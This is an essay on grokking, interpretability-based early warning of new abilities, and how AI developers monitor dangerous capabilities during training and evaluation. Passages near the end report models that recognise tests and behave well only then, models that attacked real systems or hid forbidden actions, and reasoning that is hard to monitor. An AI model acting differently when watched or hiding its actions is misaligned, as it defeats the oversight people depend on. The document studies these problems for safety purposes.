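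To test whether this mattered, the researchers saved checkpoints from one model, then trained a second model from scratch while forcing it to use the attention patterns from one of those checkpoints. The later in the plateau the checkpoint came from, the faster the second model learned. With patterns from after the plateau, the second model had no plateau. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model, probably because at that stage the first model was attending to the kind of fact being asked for and ignoring the name.

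They attribute the delay to the fact that, when the model gets an answer wrong, the correction has to travel the same route in reverse to reach the parts that process the name. Until attention links the two positions, most of the correction goes to irrelevant words, so the model stores facts very slowly.

This is good evidence for hidden progress in a language model. The loss is a continuous measure, so the scoring method did not create the plateau. In modular addition, leftover memorised answers masked a finished circuit, but that did not happen here because the biographies never repeated. However, the text was artificial, the model was small, and how long the progress stayed hidden depended heavily on the data. The plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others.

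The transplant also wouldn't work well as a live warning. An observer would have to train a second model long enough to see whether it learns faster, and could spend that time training the first. Rising attention to names is easier to measure, but someone has to suspect that names matter before measuring it.

Zucchet and colleagues found that the length of the plateau depended more on the data than on model size. They suggest that some abilities that seem to emerge with size may come from training larger models for longer. If so, some jumps that seem to come from increasing model size actually happen over the course of training, and earlier checkpoints might show signs of them.

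### Did OLMoE grok?

Language models train on most of their pretraining text about once, which is the main reason to doubt that they grok. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, nevertheless report grokking in OLMoE, an openly published model with 7 billion weights. They examined ten evenly spaced checkpoints on mathematics, code, commonsense questions and chemistry. They describe the grokking as "local" because the model memorises different groups of text at different times and later improves on related test questions, rather than grokking all at once.

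Li and colleagues define memorisation much more broadly than usual. They count a training passage as memorised from the first checkpoint at which its loss is low and stays within 0.05 of its final value. A passage can meet this condition without the model having stored it and, as they acknowledge, even before the model has trained on it. Predictable text can have a low loss because the model has already learned general patterns.

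The researchers also set the cut-off for low loss so that 20 to 25 per cent of passages in each subject qualified before the end of training, which favours easy text. By definition, the loss of a "memorised" passage hardly changes afterwards, so the flat training curve before each delayed improvement is partly a result of how passages were selected.

Sorting the test questions creates a similar problem. Li and colleagues grouped questions by the checkpoint from which the model answered them correctly almost every time. Each group's accuracy must therefore be high after that checkpoint and is likely to be lower before it, even if the model learned nothing. Suppose a model guesses at random on 10,000 four-option questions at each of ten checkpoints. By chance, it will answer more than 100 of them wrong at the seventh checkpoint and right at the last three, which puts them in the group for the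 eighth. Its accuracy on those questions will be about 25 per cent through the sixth checkpoint, zero at the seventh and 100 per cent from the eighth. OLMoE did learn during training, but a sharp rise in a group selected this way can't show how suddenly it learned.

The delay depends on how training groups are paired with test groups. Li and colleagues paired them by how similar their text was, which does not establish that learning one led to success on the other. They also concentrated on passages that stabilised early, to leave more checkpoints to study afterwards. If a training group stabilises at the second of ten checkpoints and the test groups are spread evenly across all ten, even a randomly chosen test group will stabilise later 80 per cent of the time.

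They also found that groups which stabilised later had longer delays, which random pairing would not easily explain. Later groups have less time left, so chance should give them shorter delays. But the curves they present for this finding cover only four pairs, all from mathematics. They checked that other cut-offs for memorisation gave the same trend in the model's internals, but they did not repeat this check for the delay.

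The sorting problem does not affect the overall benchmark scores. These scores began to improve steadily only after the loss on many passages had stabilized, and they began later for mathematics and code than for the other subjects. The lag is real, but a model would normally learn to solve mathematics problems later than it learns to predict easy passages about mathematics, because solving the problems is harder.

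### What the routing measures can predict

Li and colleagues also claim that OLMoE's internals can show when it is generalising. The model is a mixture of experts. Each layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. For each passage, the researchers listed the main experts in every layer. They then counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one passage's list into another's.

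After the loss on a group of passages stopped falling, their routes through the model's experts became more alike. The similarity between routes for mathematics and routes for code showed no steady change, so this was not simply a drift affecting all text. Choices of expert also became more consistent from one layer to the next. The model was evidently still reorganising during this period.

Both measures correlated strongly with test accuracy, with absolute values of 0.92 or above, while training and validation loss correlated much more weakly. But Li and colleagues calculated these correlations only over checkpoints after accuracy had begun its sustained rise. The results therefore show that routing can track an improvement already under way, but not that it can predict one.

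The correlations also seem to rest on very few checkpoints. For mathematics, the reported rank correlation between consistency and accuracy is 0.9487, which is the value four checkpoints would give if both measures ranked them in the same order except for one tie. The figures for the other subjects match what four, five or six checkpoints would give. With so few, almost any quantity that rises steadily through training would correlate strongly with accuracy.

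### A closer analogue in small models

In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) study grammar by comparing examples whose wording could have appeared in a model's training data with examples whose wording could not have. They object that the OLMoE study by Li and colleagues made no such comparison. They add that Li and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it, which makes it hard to tell what pretraining alone had done.

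They trained models with 35 million, 60 million and 130 million weights on web text for 2,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 100. For each BLiMP sentence pair, they picked out the phrase that contains the grammatical contrast, such as "this sketch" against "this sketches". If either version appeared word for word in the training text, the pair counted as exposed. They then measured how much later the model reached 80 per cent accuracy on unexposed pairs than on exposed ones. These are the delays in three runs of the 60-million-weight model:

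| Grammatical contrast | Delay in steps |
|---|---|
| this sketch / this sketches | 500, 200, 100 |
| Paula references / Paula reference | 500, 300, 400 |
| students perform / student perform | 300, 900, never reached 80% |
| the mushroom went / the mushroom gone | 500, 600, 500 |
| there is soon to be / there is willing to be | 500, 400, 400 |

To check whether the delays were noise, Muckatira and colleagues randomly divided the same pairs 1,000 times, keeping the group sizes the same. In 13 of the 14 runs that could be tested, fewer than 5 per cent of the random divisions produced a delay as long as the real one.

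However, the five contrasts in the table are not a random sample of grammar. The researchers started with BLiMP's 67 sets of sentence pairs and dropped those that the models learned too early or too late, those where they couldn't isolate a suitable phrase, and those with too few exposed pairs. This left six sets, and they dropped one more because it showed no delay in any run. So five of the six sets they could test had a delay.

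Random division also does not rule out a simpler explanation. Phrases that appear in a sample of web text tend to contain common words, which a model learns sooner. The model might therefore do better on exposed pairs even if it never relied on having seen the exact phrase. A pair also counted as exposed if its phrase appeared at any point in the 2,000 steps, including after the model had reached 80 per cent.

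Even taken at face value, the delays are unlike the long flat stretch in modular addition, because accuracy on unexposed pairs was often already rising while accuracy on exposed ones approached 80 per cent. A continuous score also gave advance signs of the improvement. For "this sketch", the average difference in log-probability between the right and wrong sentences across the whole set rose from −2.34 at step 200 to −0.82 at step 400 and +0.57 at step 600, while accuracy went from 17 to 44 to 72 per cent.

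Muckatira and colleagues also found that, in a few attention heads, the word that had to agree began to attend much more to the word it had to agree with. For "this sketch", one head's attention from the noun to "this" rose by about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. But they identified these heads by comparing the model at step 100 with the model once it had reached 80 per cent on unexposed pairs, which shows that the heads changed along with the behaviour but not whether they changed first.

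### A measure that does not need a known circuit

Unlike all of these measures, the local learning coefficient doesn't depend on knowing what kind of mechanism to look for. It comes from a branch of statistics called singular learning theory, and it measures how precisely a network's weights have to be set for the network to perform as well as it does.

Some small changes to a model's weights keep the loss within a small amount ε of its current minimum. The volume of the resulting settings shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε gets smaller, and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. With a single weight *x* and a loss of *x*², the acceptable range is 2√ε wide, so λ is ½. With a loss of *x*⁴, which is much flatter near zero, the range is 2ε^¼ wide and λ is ¼. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first range by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of 10. A weight that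 has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ.

A low coefficient therefore means that many nearby settings work equally well, which researchers treat as a sign of a simpler solution. If training builds a new mechanism, more weights may need particular values, and the coefficient should change. Nobody can calculate the volume exactly for a real network, so researchers estimate it by sampling settings near the current one.

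Barez and colleagues report that the coefficient changes in transformers at about the times known structures form. Using a version that examines one attention head at a time, researchers separated the heads in a two-layer model by function without specifying the types in advance. They also used it to find a previously undescribed circuit that handles common sequences of tokens even when other words come between them.

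That makes the coefficient attractive as an alarm for abilities that no one has studied. But the version for individual heads takes a lot of computation, and researchers have used it only on toy models. It is also hard to tell from a change in a single number which ability is forming. According to the survey, researchers have matched changes in the coefficient to events only after training, and have not yet used one to predict a transition.

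### Nearly all the evidence looks backwards

Barez and colleagues reach the same conclusion about internal warning signs in general. They accept the BERT and fact-learning results as evidence that such signs can appear before a model shows an ability, but call for tests in which researchers make the prediction before they know the outcome.

However, some measures need less hindsight than others. The attention score for BERT came from earlier research on other BERT models, so unlike restricted loss, it did not depend on the finished version of the run under study. Chen and colleagues could have calculated it at every checkpoint as a new model trained and predicted that grammatical ability was coming. According to the survey, abilities usually appear at similar stages in repeated runs, so one completed run could provide a rough timetable for the next, although some runs differ substantially.

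A measure developed on a finished model can also fail on earlier checkpoints for technical reasons. A model may represent the same information in different directions at different times, so a detector built on one checkpoint works less well on another. Mechanisms can also change function. Some induction heads later become heads that identify which task a set of examples demonstrates. A detector for the finished version might miss the early one, or find a familiar structure that has a different function.

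Researchers have made the most progress on a narrower forecasting problem, predicting which passages a large model will memorise. Barez and colleagues describe methods that use smaller models, or early checkpoints of the large one, to predict this before the full training run is complete. They consider such forecasting underdeveloped for the broader changes in ability that matter to safety.

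## Did grokking show that interpretability can serve safety?

The modular-addition result became an early showcase for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which computations a trained network performs. Its reputation rests on having explained something at all, which is different from warning of an ability before it appears. Nobody has yet used a mechanism found inside a network to forecast a dangerous ability.

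### Why the result attracted attention

When Neel Nanda took up grokking, it was already a puzzle that researchers with no particular interest in interpretability wanted to explain. The network was also tiny and the task had an exact mathematical structure, so one person could work out the network's method by studying its weights. Nanda admits he picked such a convenient problem half by accident.

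The explanation was unusually complete. The network produces about 1.44 million logits, one for each candidate answer to each of the 12,769 sums in the table. Nanda and colleagues replaced them all with a formula containing five adjustable numbers, one for each key frequency. The formula's test loss was about 80 per cent lower than the network's.

By reading the weights, researchers also learned why the test score jumped so late, which they could not have learned from the loss curves alone. This was one of the few times interpretability research had answered a question that people outside the field were asking.

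### What Nanda thinks people overrate

Nanda has since reviewed the work and is proud of it, but values it for different reasons than many of its admirers do. The 2022 post presented the link between grokking and phase transitions as its most important claim. Nanda now ranks the findings about grokking, and the trigonometric algorithm itself, well below the demonstration that a nontrivial and unexpected algorithm could be reverse-engineered from a trained network. Nanda adds that real models are far more complicated, and that even this one has details nobody fully understood.

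Nanda says people are too interested in the algorithm and in grokking for their own sake. Nanda also disagreed with a reader who called the post some of the most significant alignment work in recent years.

Nanda also counts the work as a major success in drawing people into the field, though the effect is hard to measure. The post ended with a list of follow-up projects that a newcomer could try on tiny models in a browser notebook, and an offer to hire an assistant. A conference later accepted the paper and gave it a spotlight, but Nanda guesses that publication accounted for less than half of the recruiting benefit and that going viral on Twitter did more to spread the word. Nanda thinks it plausible that, at the margin, less alignment effort should go into mechanistic interpretability, but is still glad that the field grew, partly because it attracted people who would not otherwise have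 worked on alignment.

This assessment is awkward for the early-warning argument, which depends on the part of the work that Nanda values less. Proof that a network can be understood is encouraging for anyone who hopes to understand larger ones, but it doesn't follow that researchers will reach that understanding before the ability appears.

### Three routes to larger models

Nanda and colleagues acknowledged in their 2023 paper that the analysis had taken a great deal of manual effort and that its measures applied only to small networks on one task. In an appendix, they sketched three possible ways to go further: fully understanding the mechanism behind an ability in a large model, using small models as a guide to a partial understanding, or finding measures that need no human understanding.

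A full understanding of a model's mechanisms should give the best measures, since both restricted loss and excluded loss came from it, but it has also proved the hardest to achieve. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, acknowledges that a complete account has been difficult to obtain, and the interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both turned towards other work. More effort would not remove the problem of timing either. Researchers can analyse a mechanism only once it exists, so a full account of one model helps with forecasting only if the same mechanism forms in the next model.

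Partial understanding has a better record, because what researchers learned about induction heads and about BERT's attention to grammar carried over from one model to another. But neither finding gave them much warning of sudden capability gains.

Measures that need no human understanding would be the most useful if they worked, because they could cover abilities that nobody had thought to study. So far they have mostly given poor warning, as with effective rank and the commutator defect. Mehendale and Chopra also tried a more careful measure than effective rank, counting how many directions in a table of weights the network needs to keep its outputs within 10 per cent of their usual values. In their transformer, the count fell from at least a quarter of the available directions to about a tenth, but this happened during the jump rather than before it.

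The original paper contains a smaller example of the same problem. Nanda and colleagues also applied the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality, to the strengths of the waves in the weights. A high value means that a few waves have most of the strength. An observer could compute it without knowing which frequencies the network would end up using, but it gave less warning than excluded loss, which required that knowledge. The Gini coefficient rose sharply only in the cleanup phase, along with the test score, whereas excluded loss had by then been rising for thousands of epochs.

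### A method that began with modular arithmetic

Jennifer Lin's work shows what can happen when researchers try to generalise from the showcase. Lin studied the empirical neural tangent kernel, or eNTK, which measures how far a training step on one input would change the network's output on another. For inputs *x* and *x*′ and a network with output *f*,

*K*(*x*, *x*′) = the sum over every weight *w* of (slope of *f*(*x*) in *w*) × (slope of *f*(*x*′) in *w*)

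In a network with one weight, *w*, and output *f*(*x*) = *wx*, the slopes of the output with respect to *w* at inputs 2 and 3 are 2 and 3, so *K* = 6. A small step of size η to raise the output at 2 increases the weight by 2η, which raises the output at 3 by 6η. If *K* were zero, a step on one input would not change the output at the other.

Computing *K* for every pair of inputs gives a large table, which eigenanalysis breaks into separate patterns ranked by strength. The hope was that the strongest patterns would correspond to features (the properties of the input that the network had learned to use), so that nobody would have to guess the features beforehand.

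This worked well on modular addition. *Finding features in neural networks with the empirical NTK*, an early account of the method, reported that strength dropped sharply after the top few patterns, and that those patterns aligned with the waves in the solution. Changes in the ranking during training also tracked grokking. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) extended the method to a one-layer transformer and to Gemma-3-270M, a small language model from Google, where some of the strongest patterns also appeared interpretable.

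In the arithmetic network, the patterns rotated into line with the features while the network was learning them, and the gap in strength opened afterwards. Lin then wanted to know whether both findings would hold more widely. Because the arithmetic result was so simple, Lin hoped to explain it with mean-field theory, which replaces a huge number of interacting weights with their average behaviour. The work included a summary of an earlier analysis of the state such a network settles into, and a new analysis of how it gets there.

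In *Progress Report*, Lin (2026) announced on 25 November that the eNTK would get lower priority as a way of identifying features.

Even if both patterns had proved general, they would have been limited as warnings. A gap that opens after the features have formed can only confirm a change. Rotation starts earlier, but an observer can't tell that a pattern is turning towards a feature without knowing which feature to compare it with. In modular addition, the features were waves that researchers already knew about.

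### A second way to add

Researchers who build a monitor around a known circuit assume that a new network will solve the task in the same way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that this assumption can be wrong even for modular addition. Some of their networks learned the rotation method, which the paper calls the Clock, while others learned a different method, the Pizza. Some ran more than one method at once. Small changes to the settings or the starting weights could determine which method a network learned, even with the same training data.

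Both methods place the two numbers on a dial. The Clock multiplies sines and cosines together to add the two turns. The Pizza takes the average of the two positions, which is the midpoint of a straight line between them:

midpoint = cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (the point on the dial at angle *w*(*a* + *b*)/2)

The midpoint therefore lies in the direction of half the total turn, or opposite it if the cosine is negative. Either way, the line through the midpoint and the centre of the dial identifies the sum. Networks whose attention was fixed to weight both numbers equally tended to use this method, while those with ordinary attention, which can help with the multiplication, tended to use the Clock.

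Averaging works poorly when the two numbers sit on nearly opposite sides of the dial, because the midpoint falls close to the centre and its direction is hard to make out. For 50 + 70 at frequency 14, the numbers land on marks 22 and 76 of 113, and the midpoint is only 0.07 of the way from the centre to the rim. At frequency 35 it is 0.82 of the way out, so a Pizza network using both frequencies would have to rely on frequency 35 for this sum. The Clock doesn't have this problem, because it gives a full-strength answer for every pair.

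Would the measures from the 2023 paper have noticed a Pizza forming? Probably, because they look at the network's outputs. A Pizza network scores each candidate answer *c* at roughly

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The second factor is exactly what the Clock produces. The first averages about 0.64 over all pairs, so a filter that keeps only the Clock's waves would still pick them up at about two-thirds of their usual strength. Restricted loss should therefore fall much as before. But a monitor designed to detect the multiplication step in the middle of the network could give no warning while the network learned to add.

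That is fairly good news for modular addition, but it depends on every correct method giving the same answer to every sum, which makes the outputs of different methods resemble each other. An ability such as deceiving an evaluator has no fixed set of correct answers. Two models might do it through different circuits and with different outward behaviour, and a detector for one would be of little use for finding the other. If such a detector finds nothing, the known circuit is absent, but the model may still have the ability.

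### Are the parts already readable?

The case for optimism about full understanding has become stronger in one respect. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that individual neurons in large models are mostly understandable. This goes against a view Cammarata had helped establish.

The older view began with neurons that seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons, wherever they will not interfere. If so, a researcher has to separate the concepts before studying the network, usually by training a second model to approximate the first.

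Cammarata now thinks the original evidence was misread. It came from InceptionV1, an image model whose last layer had almost no neurons that people could easily interpret. Later improvements in architecture made 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, with no change to the model's size or training data. Models across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Smaller models had neurons for broader concepts, such as cars in general, where a bigger model had separate neurons for many kinds of car.

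Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Many apparent oddities come from how neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had two unrelated jobs.

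These figures are far higher than in 2023, when an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Both the models and the tools have changed since then, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the 90 per cent figure depends on what one counts as a single job and how much weak activity one includes.

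The claim does fit the modular-addition network, where most neurons largely followed a single frequency. But labelling the neurons was only part of explaining that network, and early warning also depends on when neurons become readable. In the network that He and colleagues studied, neurons started with a mixture of frequencies and only later settled on one. A neuron that is easy to read at the end of training may therefore have been hard to read when a warning would have been useful.

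Interpretability methods can also find meaning that isn't there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) reports that several popular methods can produce plausible explanations of networks that have random weights and have learned nothing. The title refers to an experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found apparent signs of social emotion because it didn't correct for the number of comparisons. The paper recommends that researchers test each explanation against a stated alternative and report how uncertain it is.

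By that standard the modular-addition work holds up well, because the memorisation phase of the same run provided a comparison without the circuit. Neuron labels need a similar test. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a forum post replying to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) proposes testing whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. The suggested test cases are gibberish, attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, and newly invented patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. This is a fair demand, since a warning system would matter most for behaviour that nobody has yet catalogued.

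### From explaining everything to nearer-term tools

Nanda's own priorities have also changed. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Nanda, Josh Engels and others, describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would directly help advanced AI go well. The team now wants to measure its progress by experiment instead of assuming that deeper understanding will eventually prove useful.

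One example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in the model's internal activity associated with this recognition and subtracted it. The model then misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. The subtraction removed only part of the model's awareness of being tested, so the rate might still be different if the model believed no one was testing it.

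The researchers needed only one usable direction and a way to check that changing it affected behaviour, not a circuit diagram of Claude. Their finding is better evidence that interpretability can serve safety than anything in the grokking experiments, because it corrected a false reassurance about a model that was about to be released. As in the early-warning argument, behavioural tests looked clean while the internals held something relevant. But this model already had the tendency and the tests failed to bring it out, whereas in grokking the network could not yet do the sums.

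Anthropic made a similar change over the following year. Its interpretability team had aimed to explain models completely by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey set out new priorities that favoured work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes models at other levels of detail.

Part of the reason is that a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Lindsey also points to a growing need to investigate AI systems that misbehave, including cases where they attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators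 want to know what the model was responding to when it acted, which its outputs may not reveal.

Researchers have found it easier to translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language than to account for it completely. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of the model under study. One copy turns a set of internal activations into a written description. The other sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the activations. Training rewards the pair for close reconstructions, so the description has to carry information about the original activations.

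Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Unlike restricted loss, the method doesn't require anyone to know the circuit in advance. Its weakness is that training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with other methods.

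Cammarata's optimism and Lindsey's change of priorities are compatible. Researchers might be able to understand neurons one at a time but take too long to explain fully how they work together, since companies replace their models every few months. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activity into text, though Lindsey considers them too unreliable to be a primary line of defence.

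## What could this add to the monitoring of dangerous capabilities?

The large AI developers already monitor dangerous capabilities, mostly by testing what a model can do. An internal warning signal would be worth having only if it detected something these tests miss, or detected it sooner. How likely that is depends on when developers run the tests and how large a safety margin they leave for sudden gains.

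### When developers run their tests

Developers set out their testing rules in documents called frontier safety policies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed such policies in 2023, and twelve developers had published one by the time METR wrote *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A typical policy names a level of ability that would be dangerous without extra safeguards and explains how the developer will test for it and respond if a model reaches it.

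Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google assesses each new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company, though it may skip this for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. The framework's dangerous capability levels cover help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and the automation of AI research. For later versions of a model, Google looks for important new capabilities at the end of a round of post-training, the stage after pretraining that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. It repeats the full assessment if the gains could undermine its original case for accepting the risk.

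Google sets "alert thresholds" low enough that a model should trigger an alert before it could reach a dangerous level between two assessments. This safety margin works if ability grows at a fairly steady pace. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or move the thresholds, but only after it has noticed the change. If a score stays flat and then passes both the alert threshold and the dangerous level before the next assessment, the margin gives no warning.

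In 2024, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* set a goal of testing the company's models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) and after every three months of fine-tuning.

A sixfold increase in computing power can cover most of a training run. In the main modular-addition run by Nanda and colleagues, every epoch used about the same amount of computing power, so someone who tested the network at epoch 1,400, as memorisation finished, would next test it at epoch 8,400 and then at epoch 50,400. The first two tests would show poor performance on new sums. The third would never happen, because the run ended at epoch 40,000, by which time the network could add almost perfectly. A safety margin based on test accuracy wouldn't have helped, since accuracy was still low at the second test. Frontier models may behave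 quite differently.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI runs automated tests on every frontier model it plans to release. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI chose beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous level. If the results leave doubt, an internal safety group can recommend slower, more thorough testing, such as attacks by human experts or studies in a biology laboratory.

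OpenAI's rules for testing during development are looser. The company selects a checkpoint to test if its forecasts and its analysis of possible harms suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. An internal warning signal would be a natural input to those forecasts.

OpenAI also allows for tests that underestimate a model. It treats any single result as a lower bound, because people may later find better ways to draw out what the model can do. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI has also treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This sensibly guards against missing abilities a model already has, but it helps less with abilities the model has yet to gain.

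Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its released models and some that only its staff use. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses much greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier ones. The 30 days start with that decision, which could come well after the ability appeared.

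### Internal measurements already in use

OpenAI now monitors its models' internal activity during some training runs. It described the system in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early signs that OpenAI's Astra model might be exceptionally good at hacking. Small detectors called activation classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which search the model's actions and available reasoning for data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards.

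OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during evaluation or reinforcement learning, which is training by reward that usually comes after pretraining. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

This does use internal measurements during training, but for a different purpose. The classifiers detect signs that a model is misbehaving now, whereas an early-warning signal would have to show that an ability is forming before the model can use it. A classifier normally learns from examples of what it should detect, and nobody has examples of a model's internals just before it gains an ability that no model has had. Anthropic similarly intends to use mechanistic interpretability to assess how Claude tends to behave, and its existing interpretability-based monitors also mainly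 examine conduct.

OpenAI's system at least shows that it is practical for a developer to read a model's internal activity throughout a large training run, if the developer considers the risk serious enough.

### Two jumps in hacking ability

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range based on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

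On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models had solved the Zero Energy test in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in eleven before an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. These conditions made the test easier than a real attack, but the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer models is still striking.

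Claude Mythos Preview also showed a jump on a more graded measure. In June, the research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index for *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*. Most of the benchmarks measured how well a model could build an exploit, a working attack on a known flaw. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend. The model arrived in April, while the trend predicted a score like this around November. That lead is longer than the maximum gap between Anthropic's Risk Reports.

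AISI had similar trouble with its own trend. In November 2025, it estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, it had cut the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend by a wide margin. It remained unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

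OpenAI also had little notice of Astra's cyber ability. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests, it could not rule out that the model had "Critical" cyber ability, the highest level in its framework. By 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet that level. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. The tests detected this ability before OpenAI released the model, but they did not predict it before it emerged.

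### Why these jumps are not evidence of grokking

Both cases are jumps between released models, and the public results don't show how Astra's or Mythos Preview's hacking ability grew from one checkpoint to the next.

The Zero Energy result is also all-or-nothing, and such scores can make a modest improvement look dramatic. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol also had twelve attempts. At 95 per cent confidence, no successes in twelve attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 22 per cent, and twelve successes with a rate as low as 78 per cent. If a break-in takes twenty steps and one failure ruins it, a 22 per cent success rate requires each step to work about 93 per cent of the time, and a 78 per cent rate requires about 99 per cent. An improvement of six percentage points per step could therefore explain the difference between the two results. Real attackers can retry a failed step, so these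 figures are not estimates of what happened, but they show that a pass-or-fail result is a poor measure of how much the underlying ability changed.

More detailed tests found that cyber capability improved unevenly from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular measured a sharp overall rise, but GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent on evasion, compared with 51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

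OpenAI would need to run graded tests on Astra's saved checkpoints to find out whether anything like grokking occurred. A long flat stretch followed by a fast rise would be consistent with hidden progress, which researchers could then look for. A steady rise would mean more frequent testing would have been enough.

A developer needs warning of a large gain in ability whether it comes from grokking, a better training method or a bigger model. But an internal signal can only help with gains that develop during a training run, and no one outside the AI companies knows how many important gains do.

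### Other ways to forecast

Some alternatives to monitoring internal signals don't require understanding a model's mechanisms. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues used models that did no better than chance at a task to try to predict whether models trained with more compute would be able to do it. They fine-tuned the weaker models, or trained them further on examples of the task, which made the ability appear at a smaller scale than it otherwise would have. They then varied the number of examples and fitted a curve to estimate when the ability would appear without fine-tuning.

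Snell and colleagues tested this on four standard benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school mathematics, common sense and grammar. In some cases, they could accurately predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. That range is useful, but it is smaller than the sixfold gap in compute between evaluations in Google DeepMind's 2024 schedule.

Unlike most internal signals, the method forecasts a specific ability. However, its main tests were retrospective, because larger models had already shown the jump on all four benchmarks. The forecaster also has to know which ability to worry about and have examples of it to train on. For an ability like designing a weapon, collecting those examples and training models on them would itself be risky.

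Fine-tuning may detect some of the hidden progress that interpretability researchers look for. If a circuit is half built, a little extra training might be enough to finish it. That is speculation, but a developer could test it by fine-tuning several checkpoints from a period when performance was flat and seeing whether later ones need fewer examples to gain the capability.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues studied a different problem, which is that a model may behave well in a test of a few thousand requests and still produce something dangerous when millions of people use it. For each request, they estimated the probability of a harmful response, even when that probability was tiny. The highest probability they found rose predictably as they tried more requests, so they could forecast it for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested.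 For example, a developer could use a trial with 10,000 requests to forecast for a release with 10 million.

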